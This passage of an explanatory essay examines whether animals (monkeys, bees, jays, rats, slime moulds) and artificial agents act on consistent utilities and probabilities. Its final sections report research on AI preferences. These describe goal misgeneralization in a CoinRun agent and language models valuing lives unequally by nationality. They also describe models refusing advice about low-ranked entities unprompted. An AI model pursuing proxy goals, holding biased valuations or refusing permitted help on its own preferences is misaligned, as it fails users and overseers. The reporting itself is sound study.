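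The monkeys reversed a preference outright in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%), and one monkey accounted for 8 of the 9. Smaller shifts were much more common. In 50 tests (46%), a monkey favoured the safer option significantly more often in one pair than in the other.

Not all of these shifts violate the axiom. Suppose a monkey maximizes expected utility but makes mistakes, more often when two options are close in value. If one option is better by 1 unit, the monkey might choose it 73% of the time. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides this difference by four, so the monkey would then choose the better option only 56% of the time. The tests that change a part shared by both options avoid this problem because they don't change the difference in expected utility. The monkeys' choices shifted significantly in 22 of those 54 tests, so their choices do violate the axiom.

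The monkeys usually violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction from Allais's pattern. In 41 of the 50 tests with a significant shift, they leaned towards the riskier option in the first pair and the safer one in the second.

Probability weighting can explain this too, if the weights differ from those that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for people. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues fitted a curve to one monkey, Monkey B, that converts a probability of 0.1 to a weight of about 0.03, 0.5 to about 0.50, and 0.9 to about 0.94, so it shrinks small probabilities and slightly enlarges high ones. They estimated that 0.25 ml was worth about 0.37 to this monkey, on a scale where 0.5 ml is worth 1.

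With these numbers, the monkey should prefer an even chance of 0.5 ml, worth 0.50, to a certain 0.25 ml, worth 0.37. If both probabilities are divided by five, the first option becomes a 0.1 chance of 0.5 ml, worth 0.034. The second becomes a 0.2 chance of 0.25 ml, which has a weight of about 0.12 and is worth 0.12 × 0.37, or about 0.045. The safer option is now better, but the two values are so close that a monkey that makes occasional mistakes would choose almost evenly between them. This helps to explain why the researchers saw many small shifts and few reversals.

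The weights are not the monkeys' subjective probabilities. For another monkey, Monkey A, the fitted weight of an even chance is about 0.81. If that were a probability, the probabilities of two equally likely results would add up to about 1.62 instead of 1.

### How far expected utility is from the truth

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues compared three models of the monkeys' choices. The first multiplies each amount of juice by its probability. The second is expected utility, which replaces amounts with utilities, and the third also weights the probabilities. Their scores penalize a model for fitting badly and for having more adjustable numbers, so lower is better:

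| | Amount of juice | Expected utility | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey A | 204.4 | 149.5 | 140.5 |
| Monkey B | 144.8 | 118.7 | 114.4 |
| Monkey C | 216.8 | 115.6 | 110.4 |

Weighting improves the fit for every monkey, but most of the total improvement comes from replacing amounts with utilities. For two monkeys, weighting also improves predictions of choices not used for fitting, but it makes no significant difference for Monkey B. Expected utility is therefore a good approximation for these animals, though strictly false.

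To compare people's departures from utility maximization with the monkeys', the researchers collected 39 human studies of the tests in which a shared part changes. Most of these studies used gambles that the monkeys never saw, so the researchers used the monkeys' results to predict which way monkeys would have shifted on them. The prediction matched the direction of the human shift in 32 of the 39 studies. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 26, because about two-thirds of the human studies shifted that way. Predictions in reverse, from people to monkeys, were right 70% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common direction.

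The monkeys reversed their preferences less often than people usually do. They had made tens of thousands of choices and drunk the rewards, whereas in most human studies each person answers a few questions once. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that this long practice may explain the difference, so the result does not show that monkeys are more rational.

### From a violation to "no utility"

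A failure of independence does not show that slime moulds, bees or monkeys have no utilities. If an animal's preferences among gambles are transitive and continuous, we can still give each gamble a number such that the animal prefers the gamble with the higher number, though we can't calculate that number by multiplying utilities by probabilities. Circular preferences are more serious, because no numbers can represent them unless we describe the options differently.

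Violations also differ in size. The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring a violation of GARP by how much we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets to remove the conflict. The woman who bought 2 apples and 3 oranges on Monday could have bought Tuesday's basket that day for $7 of her $8, and on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for $7 of her $8. If we treat her as having only $7 to spend each day, neither choice shows a strict preference and the conflict disappears. Her score is 7/8, where 1 is perfect consistency. A utility function might still predict her shopping quite well.

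An apparent violation may also come from a change in the animal's state. In 2004 Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik pointed out that experimenters can tell a person about a third option, but a bird has to learn about it by trying it repeatedly. This affects how much the bird eats, and a hungrier bird may have different preferences. In their experiments with starlings, adding an inferior third option changed the birds' choices between the other two when it also changed their energy reserves. When the researchers removed the difference in reserves, the effect disappeared.

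This makes it harder to interpret other experiments in which the third option changed how much the animals ate. It also makes it harder to find out whether any individual is consistent. Experimenters can't tell from testing each animal once, as Katzen and colleagues did, but if they test one animal many times, its appetite may change between tests, as the monkeys' crossing points did.

A third option can change an animal's choice between two others even if the animal's reserves stay the same. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal maximizing its rate of food intake can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the options present now may carry information about what will be available soon.

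Suppose a jay finds a peanut worth 10 units that takes ten minutes to open, and a seed worth 4 that takes two minutes. To maximize its rate of intake, the jay should subtract from each food's value what it could gather elsewhere in the same time. If it expects to gather 0.5 units a minute elsewhere, the peanut has a net value of 10 − 5 = 5 and the seed 4 − 1 = 3, so it should take the peanut. Now add a berry worth 1 that takes two minutes to eat, and suppose berries appear when food is about to become plentiful. Seeing the berry, the jay expects to gather 1 unit a minute elsewhere. The net values are now 10 − 10 = 0 for the peanut, 4 − 2 = 2 for the seed and 1 − 2 = −1 for the berry. The jay should switch from the peanut to the seed, even though it would never choose the berry.

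Describing the outcomes more finely would make the jay's choices consistent, but it can do that for any choices, so each explanation needs its own test. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues tested theirs by controlling the starlings' reserves. An experimenter could test McNamara's by raising jays in an aviary where berries don't predict later food. If a berry still made these jays switch from the peanut to the seed, they might be following a rule that evolved because it works in the wild. The rule would be biologically rational in Kacelnik's sense, but no fixed utilities for peanuts and seeds would fit the jays' choices in the aviary.

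## Do animals act on probabilities of their own?

The monkeys that gambled for juice could see the odds on a screen. A wild jay has to learn from experience how often the householder fills the garden feeder. An experiment on its choices might show any of three things:

- *Sensitivity to frequency.* The jay goes to the garden more often when the feeder is full more often.
- *An estimate.* Something in the jay stands for how often the feeder is full. It can be wrong, and if so the jay makes the mistakes we would expect.
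- *A degree of belief.* The estimate also changes with evidence, such as the householder's footprints in the snow. It guides several actions, such as whether to visit the feeder, how long to wait there and whether to eat stored acorns instead.

Only a degree of belief meets all of decision theory's requirements for a subjective probability. The rival explanation is reinforcement, in which peanuts strengthen the jay's tendency to fly to the garden and empty feeders weaken it, without the jay estimating how often the feeder is full. To rule this out, experimenters need to find a choice that past rewards for the same response cannot explain, much as they did for rats' desires by using outcome devaluation.

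### Bumblebees on cardboard flowers

Reinforcement explains much of what bees do. Fischer, Couvillon and Bitterman (1993), in *Choice in honeybees as a function of the probability of reward*, gave honeybees ten problems of 100 trials each. In nine of them, the bees chose between two odours, and the researchers varied how often each odour led to sugar solution rather than water. A simple theory of learning predicted the results with substantial accuracy.

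Bees also respond to how much a reward varies. In *Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture*, Real (1991) describes releasing bumblebees one at a time among 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers. Each blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none, so both colours averaged 2 microlitres per flower. The five bees made 84% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real made blue the variable colour, that share fell to 23%.

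*Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) cites a survey of 59 papers that found this kind of sensitivity in nearly all of the more than two dozen species covered. Among Siberian jays, breeding adults tend to prefer a variable reward, while non-breeders tend to prefer a constant one.

But a bee could avoid variable flowers without any idea of how often they hold nectar. Harder and Real calculated that each extra microlitre of nectar in a flower adds less to a bee's rate of energy gain than the one before, partly because a larger drink takes longer. Suppose 2 microlitres are worth 4 to the bee and 6 microlitres are worth 9. Yellow flowers are then worth 3 on average and blue flowers 4, so a bee that stored only an average value for each colour would prefer blue.

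Real also tried to measure the bees' probabilities. Four-fifths of the yellow flowers now held one amount of nectar and the remaining fifth held another, while white flowers all held the same amount. He varied the two yellow amounts until the bees visited both colours equally. Let x be the common amount, y the rare amount and p the bee's probability of the common one. The combinations that leave the bee indifferent lie on a curve with slope

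−[p/(1 − p)] × [u′(x)/u′(y)],

where u′ is the utility of a little extra nectar. Where x and y are equal, the last factor is 1 and the slope depends only on p. A correct probability of 0.8 would give a slope of −4. Real fitted a straight line with a slope of −8.5 and concluded that the bees treated a probability of 0.8 more like 0.9.

He suggested that bees judge frequencies from very few flowers. A bee that remembered only its last three yellow flowers would have found the common amount of nectar in all three about half the time, and would then have given the rare amount no weight. People usually show the opposite bias and give rare events too much weight.

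If Real is right, the bees estimated the probability incorrectly. But two of the five bees supplied most of the data, and the fitted slope of −8.5 is just under two standard errors from the −4 expected with correct probabilities and linear utility. The straight line was also fitted mostly to combinations in which the rare flowers held more nectar, where diminishing utility would make it steeper. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount, and common flowers hold 1 microlitre and rare ones 4. Extra nectar is then worth twice as much in a common flower as in a rare one, so a slope of −8 would be produced both by a bee with the correct probability and by a bee that stored an average value for yellow flowers and had no probabilities.

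### First choices

An animal's first choice in a new test is better evidence against reinforcement, because no reward in the test could have shaped it. Valone describes experiments by Rakoczy and colleagues in which apes looked at two jars, each mixing food they liked with food they liked less. An experimenter drew one piece from each jar, keeping it hidden, and the ape chose between the two. In one test, the first jar held 12 preferred pieces and 3 less-liked ones, and the second held 100 preferred and 400 less-liked. Gorillas, orangutans, chimpanzees and bonobos all favoured the piece from the first jar, even on the first trial, although the second jar held far more of the preferred food.

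Bastos and Taylor tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot, with black tokens that the birds could trade for food and worthless orange ones. In one test, one jar held 20 black and 4 orange tokens and the other held 20 black and 100 orange, so counting the black tokens would not help. In another, one jar held 57 black and 63 orange tokens and the other held 3 black and 63 orange, so counting the orange tokens would not help. Four of the six birds performed above chance in each test, and the pattern was similar in the first trials.

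These animals seem to have judged a proportion by eye and used it to predict a hidden item. But an animal could also pass every test just described with a simpler rule, by subtracting the number of bad items from the number of good ones in each jar and picking the jar with the higher result. For the apes, the results would be 9 and −300. An experimenter could check for this by offering a jar of 4 good items and 1 bad alongside a jar of 20 good and 10 bad, because the first gives better odds but an animal that subtracts would pick the second.

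Valone and Balaban-Feld removed rewards in another way, by raising male fruit flies where they could see females but not mate with them. High-quality females made up 75%, 50% or 25% of those in view. When the males later had one female of each quality to court, those from the 75% group were the most selective and those from the 25% group the least. A male that had learned how common good mates are should behave this way, but so would one that simply preferred the sort of female he had seen most.

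### Rich and poor patches

None of these animals had to revise a probability as evidence came in. A forager does if it can't see how much food a patch contains. Suppose half the patches in a wood are rich, with a find on 50% of visits, and half are poor, with a find on 10%. Suppose also that a find doesn't noticeably deplete the patch. A jay enters a patch and makes three visits without finding anything. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the patch is rich should now be

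(0.5 × 0.5³) / (0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.15.

If the jay has also found food once, we multiply the rich term by 0.5 and the poor term by 0.1, and the probability is about 0.46. The chance of food on the next visit is then about 0.28, compared with 0.16 after three empty visits alone. If moving takes enough effort that the jay should leave only when this chance falls below 0.2, it should leave after three empty visits alone but stay if it has also found food once.

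Reinforcement gives similar results. Suppose a learner's value for searching starts at 0.3, the average chance of food, and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each find and towards 0 after each failure. After three empty visits its value is 0.15, almost the same as the Bayesian jay's 0.16, so an animal that leaves after a run of failures may be following either method. But the learner's value also depends on the order of events. After one find and three failures, it is 0.23 if the find came first and 0.32 if it came last, while the Bayesian jay's is 0.28 in both cases.

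They also differ over what the animal knew beforehand. In a wood where 90% of patches are rich, a jay that has made three empty visits to a patch should give a probability of 0.61 that the patch is rich. Valone thinks experiments that change this prior knowledge are perhaps the strongest tests of Bayesian foraging.

Steven Lima ran an experiment with wild downy woodpeckers in 1984. Each patch had 24 covered holes. Half the patches were always empty, and the rest were full, half full or a quarter full of food, depending on the condition. A bird with weeks of experience would do best to leave a patch if the first 1, 3 or 6 holes it opened were empty. The woodpeckers left after an average of about 1, 4 and 6. By Bayes' rule, three empty holes in the half-full condition and six in the quarter-full condition both leave a probability of roughly 0.1 that the patch contains food. The birds behaved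 as if they left when the probability fell to about that level, although they may simply have learned how long it was worth persisting in each condition.

### When a find is a reason to leave

In 2009, Biernaskie, Walker and Gegear published a test in which the simplest form of reinforcement makes a different prediction. They trained bumblebees on patches of 12 artificial flowers. For one group, every patch had 5 flowers with nectar. For the other, half the patches had 1 and half had 9, so the average was still 5. The table gives the chance that the next flower has nectar for a bee that has found some in every flower so far:

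| Flowers visited | Every patch has 5 | Half have 1, half have 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.57 |

The bees trained on patches of 5 became less likely to stay with each find. The others were most likely to stay after their second find, since a second find meant they were in a patch of 9. If rewards only strengthened the tendency to keep searching, each find should have made both groups more likely to stay.

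This took at least 45 patches of training, over two or three hours. In that time, a bee could have learned separately what searching is worth after one find, after two and so on, without any belief about how many flowers remained. Valone accepts that other explanations are possible, because the researchers did not test them. A test could let a trained bee watch another bee drain two of the five flowers. A bee that believed there were five rewards in the patch should then leave after three finds, but a bee that had only learned what to do after each number of finds should not.

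Valone's own test with black-chinned hummingbirds gave less uniform results. When patches of 12 flowers held either two or five rewards, six of seven birds gave up after fewer empty flowers the more rewards they had found. When patches held zero to seven rewards, two birds clearly showed this pattern and three clearly showed the reverse.

Wild bumblebees can appear to ignore evidence about where nectar is. *Foraging responses of bumble bees to rewardless floral patches* reports that bees visited about as many aconite flowers in patches without nectar as in ordinary ones. Nectar varies a great deal between flowers on the same aconite plant, so a Bayesian bee might do the same if it had learned that one empty flower is weak evidence about its neighbours. *Bumblebees Make Decisions as Efficiently as Humans* (Nautilus, 2026) describes a study in which bumblebees flexibly adjusted their decision-making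 to circumstances, but they could do this without using probabilities.

### What foragers leave behind

Valone finds the most evidence for Bayesian-like estimation in a different kind of test, where researchers measure how much food an animal leaves in neighboring rich and poor patches. Suppose the patches start with 12 and 8 grams of seeds. An animal that spends equal time in each might leave 6 and 4 grams. One that knows exactly how much each patch holds should leave equal amounts, such as 3 and 3. A Bayesian forager that can't tell the patches apart in advance starts by assuming that each is average, so it underestimates the rich patch and moves on slightly too soon, leaving perhaps 4 grams there and 3.5 in the poor patch. An animal that ignored its prior knowledge and went only by its average success in each patch would stay too long in the rich patch and leave less food there than in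 the poor one.

Nine species have shown the Bayesian pattern, including red knots, cranes, kangaroo rats and chimpanzees, but gradual learning could also produce it. For 21 days, Vásquez and colleagues gave 24 degus, a South American rodent, one patch with 12 grams of food and another with 8, always in the same places. The degus spent equal time at both patches for four days, showed the Bayesian pattern until day 16, and then left equal amounts of food in both. Valone interprets this as three successive strategies. But any animal that slowly learned to spend more time at the richer patch would show the Bayesian pattern between the stage of equal times and the stage of equal leftovers.

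An animal's physical state can also partly replace a probability estimate. Higginson and colleagues modelled a small bird in winter that must balance the risks of starvation and predation while food switches between scarce and plentiful. Birds that decided how hard to forage from their fat reserves alone survived almost as well as Bayesian ones, unless conditions changed quickly. Fat reserves reflect recent foraging success, and so how much food is around, without the bird needing a separate estimate.

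### A slime mould's tally

In the *two-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a chooser has to learn which of two options gives more reward while already using them. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave this problem to the slime mould *Physarum*. They placed each mould between two strips of 31 one-millimetre agar blocks. In one version, 4 blocks on one strip and 8 on the other contained oats. The mould could grow along both strips at once, and the researchers counted the strip whose end it reached first as its choice.

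When the oats were evenly spaced, the moulds explored about seven blocks on each strip before concentrating on the better one. When the oats were placed at random, they explored about eleven. In every version of the experiment with a better strip, significantly more than half of the moulds chose it. When the strips were equally good, the moulds explored both equally.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten rules that might produce this growth, including some that estimate how densely each strip is stocked with food. The best fit was a tally of successes:

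probability of growing right = R / (R + L),

where R and L are the numbers of food blocks found on each side, plus one. Suppose a mould has found food in 4 of 20 blocks on the right and in all 3 blocks on the left. An estimate of frequency would strongly favour the left, but the tally gives the right a probability of 5/9. Because the rule ignores failures, it isn't an estimate of how likely food is. It is closer to reinforcement, and Reid and colleagues point out that each part of the cell could apply it locally. Each mould took the test only once, so they attribute its success to evolution and not to practice.

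### Betting on one's own judgement

In the experiments described so far, animals estimated how often something happens. Researchers have also tested whether an animal can judge how likely its last decision is to be right. In Kiani and Shadlen's *Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons* (2009), monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and decided whether most were going left or right. They got juice for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. On half the trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkeys could instead choose a third target for a smaller but certain drink.

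The monkeys took the certain drink most often when the motion was weak or brief. They could have learned by reinforcement to do this for displays that had often led to mistakes. To rule that out, the researchers compared trials on which a monkey declined the certain drink with trials on which it was not offered one. The monkeys were more accurate when they had declined it, even on exact replays of the same dots. They must therefore have been using something internal that varied from trial to trial.

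A learned response to that internal signal might still be enough to explain the monkeys' choices. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes an artificial network that learned the task from training and took the certain reward in a pattern similar to the monkeys'. This shows that the pattern doesn't require thinking about one's own thinking. Monkeys may still have degrees of belief, since the network may have formed an internal estimate too.

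The wager also shows only whether the monkey's confidence is above or below a threshold. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, the certain drink was about 55% of the full reward. If utility were proportional to juice and mistakes had no other penalty, the monkey should take the certain drink whenever its probability of being right was below 0.55. If the certain drink was worth 70% as much to the monkey as the full reward, the threshold would be 0.7. We therefore can't infer the monkey's probability from its choices without first measuring its utilities.

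Neural recordings provide some further evidence. Kiani and Shadlen found that the neurons in the parietal cortex that reflect a developing decision also reflect how certain it is. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) report in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* that such neurons carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey makes it. These findings are correlations, but researchers have also intervened. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, suppressing a region that processes visual motion temporarily shifted both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. The same evidence therefore seems to influence both kinds of behaviour, as we would expect if a degree of belief guides them.

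A monkey's confidence does not always match its accuracy. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* attributes the mismatch to correct reasoning from limited information. For example, a monkey that can't tell exactly how hard a trial is should be somewhat overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones. Similarly, a Bayesian forager overrates poor patches and underrates rich ones.

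### How long is a reward worth waiting for?

Waiting times give a graded measure of confidence. In a 2014 study by Armin Lak, Adam Kepecs and colleagues, rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. If they had chosen correctly, water arrived after an unpredictable delay. The rats could give up and start a new trial, and they waited longer when they were more likely to be right.

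To see why a rat with degrees of belief should do this, suppose that after a correct choice, half the remaining rewards arrive in each five-second period. Every five seconds without water then halves the odds that the rat was right. A rat that starts with a probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.75 to 1 after five seconds. If a rat gives up at those odds, one that starts with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, should wait about 18 seconds. Thirst could make a rat wait longer on every trial, but would not explain why it waits longer after correct choices than after mistakes in the same session.

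The reward ends the wait, so experimenters must sometimes withhold it to find out how long the animal would have stayed. In a similar experiment with monkeys, reported in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, the animals kept a hand on their chosen picture for about 5 to 11 seconds to earn water. On roughly a fifth of correct trials, the water came only after they let go.

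When Lak and colleagues inactivated the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, waiting times tracked accuracy less closely, but the rats judged the odours as accurately as before. The link between confidence and waiting can therefore weaken without impairing the ability to decide. An experiment could test whether one estimate serves several purposes by letting the same rat sometimes wait and sometimes take a small certain reward after equally difficult choices. If the rat's confidence is a degree of belief, it should refuse the certain reward on the trials where it would wait longest.

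### Ellsberg's urns

Even an animal with a good sense of its own uncertainty might not represent it by a single number, and people often seem not to. In the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. About 70% of people prefer the known urn when offered a prize for drawing blue, according to *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*. Most still prefer it when the prize is for drawing red instead.

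Let q be a person's probability of drawing blue from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for blue requires q to be below 0.5, and preferring it for red requires 1 − q to be below 0.5, so no single value of q fits both preferences. Reversing the bet on the jay's feeder could reveal this kind of failure. We can instead describe such a person with a range of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.7. If she judges every bet by its worst case, she treats either colour from the unknown urn as a 0.3 chance. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports that explaining the problem to people weakens their aversion to the unknown urn but doesn't remove it.

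Apes and macaques also tend to avoid unknown odds. In 2011 Alexandra Rosati and Brian Hare gave chimpanzees and bonobos a choice between a reliable, moderately good food and a gamble on a better one. The apes took the gamble less often when they had no information about its odds. In 2010 Benjamin Hayden, Sarah Heilbronner and Michael Platt trained four macaques on gambles with the odds displayed, then sometimes covered part of the display. The monkeys preferred the gambles they could see in full, even when this meant getting less juice, but the preference weakened as they learned how often the covered gambles won.

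These results do not yet rule out that the animals act on a single probability for the covered gamble. A macaque that expects a covered gamble to win 40% of the time should prefer a displayed one that wins 50% of the time, and its preference should change as experience corrects the estimate. Ellsberg's argument depends on switching the winning colour without changing the urns. An experimenter could do the same by training a monkey to bet on either of two colours and covering the proportions in one gamble. If the monkey preferred the displayed gamble whichever colour won, no single probability would fit its choices.

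The conditions of such a test could affect its result. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that macaques gamble so readily in laboratories because the stakes are tiny, the next gamble comes within moments and they learn the odds by experience. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* reports that macaques also tend to explore unknown options to gain information. A monkey might therefore choose a covered gamble out of curiosity, even if it would avoid the same gamble when the information would be of no later use.

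## Do artificial agents act on consistent utilities?

Some programs store their probabilities and utilities as numbers that anyone with the source code can read, whereas nobody can directly read the probability a macaque gives to a covered gamble. A simple backgammon program lists its legal moves and works out which positions could follow each one, given the opponent's 36 possible dice rolls. It gives each position a value, averages the values for each move and plays the move with the highest average. That average is the move's expected utility, with each roll given a probability of 1/36.

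### A variable called "value"

A variable named "value" doesn't prove that the program has a utility. If the code that picks moves never reads it, the variable has no effect on play. If a stray minus sign makes the program pick the move with the lowest average, the program avoids the positions it labels valuable. A programmer can check by tracing how the variable affects the choice of move, much as a biologist would have to trace the role of a state in a worm's nervous system.

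The "value" the program gives a position is also partly a belief. If the program assigns final outcomes a utility of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the value of an earlier position is its estimated probability of winning from there.

Behaviour can show whether those utilities are what the programmer intended. Suppose one move has a 0.6 chance of winning one point and otherwise loses one, so it gains 0.2 points on average. Another has a 0.35 chance of winning two points and a 0.15 chance of winning one, and otherwise loses one, so it gains 0.35 points on average. A program that maximizes points should choose the second move. But if each player needs only one more point to win the match, the first move is better because it wins the match with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the second. A program that still chooses the second move is maximizing points, even if its programmer intended it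 to maximize its chance of winning the match.

### The reward and what the agent pursues

In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a *reward*, a number that the training algorithm uses to make some actions more likely and others less likely. They don't write utilities into the agent's code, and the finished agent need not compute the reward. Many such agents also learn to estimate their future reward, called "value", but they use the estimate only during training, and not to choose actions.

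In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can pursue something other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Agents ignored the coin less often if its position had varied in even a small share of the training levels.

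The reward for the coin was therefore not the agent's utility, but this doesn't show that reaching the end had utility for the agent. The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same runs. Testing the agent on levels that end on the left would help separate the two explanations.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the neural network of another agent from the same project. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the agent went by altering them. These channels work more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it.

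### Measuring a language model's utilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings and other rewards. Neither step specifies how much the model should value a kayak compared with a fall in global poverty. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such preferences in 23 language models, using 500 outcomes that included these two and a devastating asteroid impact.

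Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose utilities seemed close.

To allow for inconsistent answers, they fitted a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that for each choice the agent draws a utility for each option from a bell curve and picks the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

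Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The expression in the outer brackets equals 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which they used as a measure of scale. Models with higher scores came closer to maximizing expected utility in several ways:

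- *Transitivity.* The probability that three outcomes formed a circle of preferences fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin tosses.
- *Fit.* The fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.
- *Expected utility.* The researchers added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each as if it were another outcome. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and nothing has −1, the lottery should have −0.2. The average error was smaller for models with higher scores.
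- *Free answers.* When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The lottery test is the most informative of these because it compares two ways of measuring utility. The Thurstonian method infers the difference in utility between two outcomes from how reliably the model chooses one over the other, while von Neumann's method infers it from choices between gambles. The two methods agreed more closely in more capable models, even when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the expected utility across the possible candidates. The error on lotteries without stated probabilities had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU score across models.

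The transitivity test is easier to pass. Almost everything written about asteroids and kayaks implies the same ranking, so many sets of three outcomes are easy to rank consistently. The completeness test measured how decisively a model chose, but an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes still has a complete ranking.

One study found that GPT-4o valued delayed money according to a hyperbolic curve, as people often do, which is a sign of inconsistency over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which is worth about $938 to it. If both payments are delayed by two years, they are worth about $294 and $375, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. Once the two years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000.

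### Replication, and the price of a life

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the 2025 study's measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-back choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

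The most widely discussed result of the original study was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers derived this ratio from fitted utility curves of the form U = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving ten American lives, since ln 10 is about 2.3. The ratio can be calculated this way even if the model was never given that particular choice. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports that the newer models also valued people very unequally depending on their nationality and religion.

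### Order, wording and the option not to choose

Mazeika and colleagues found that some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They also showed that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict better, which supports this interpretation.

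The same answers could also come from an incomplete ranking, like that of the jay that could not rank a peanut against a bath. GPT-4o might then still answer "A" in both orders at $3,100. The model could also have a definite preference but a bias towards "A" that decides the answer whenever the preference is weak. Averaging over both orders would improve the predictions in that case too.

Rewording the questions without changing their meaning had little effect on the utilities. GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels and prompts with typing errors. They were also stable when the question followed a long, unrelated programming task.

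Changes in the described situation can affect choices much more. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. By Joyce's rule, a treat may count as a different outcome from an ordinary purchase, but it is harder to see why paying with a gift card should make the premium product better.

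Forced choice can also create the appearance of a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. "Depends" is a sensible reply to such an abstract question, but many models also avoided choosing when given specific dilemmas.

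The rules for answering also affected how well the models' stated values predicted their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to compare values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, probably because only its clearer preferences then counted. When declining was also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers, so these last correlations are based on the few choices that remained.

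### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A rat's preference for one food over another affects how hard it presses a lever. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in language models. Five models ranked organizations and other entities, and the rankings predicted which ones the models would advise a user to donate to, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This is unsurprising, because asking which of two charities deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers.

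The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences. The evidence from other tasks was weaker. When told that a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, but the others showed no effect or a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex, multi-step tasks.

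Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on the quality of writing. They asked models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. For each model, they compared work done for an outcome it ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

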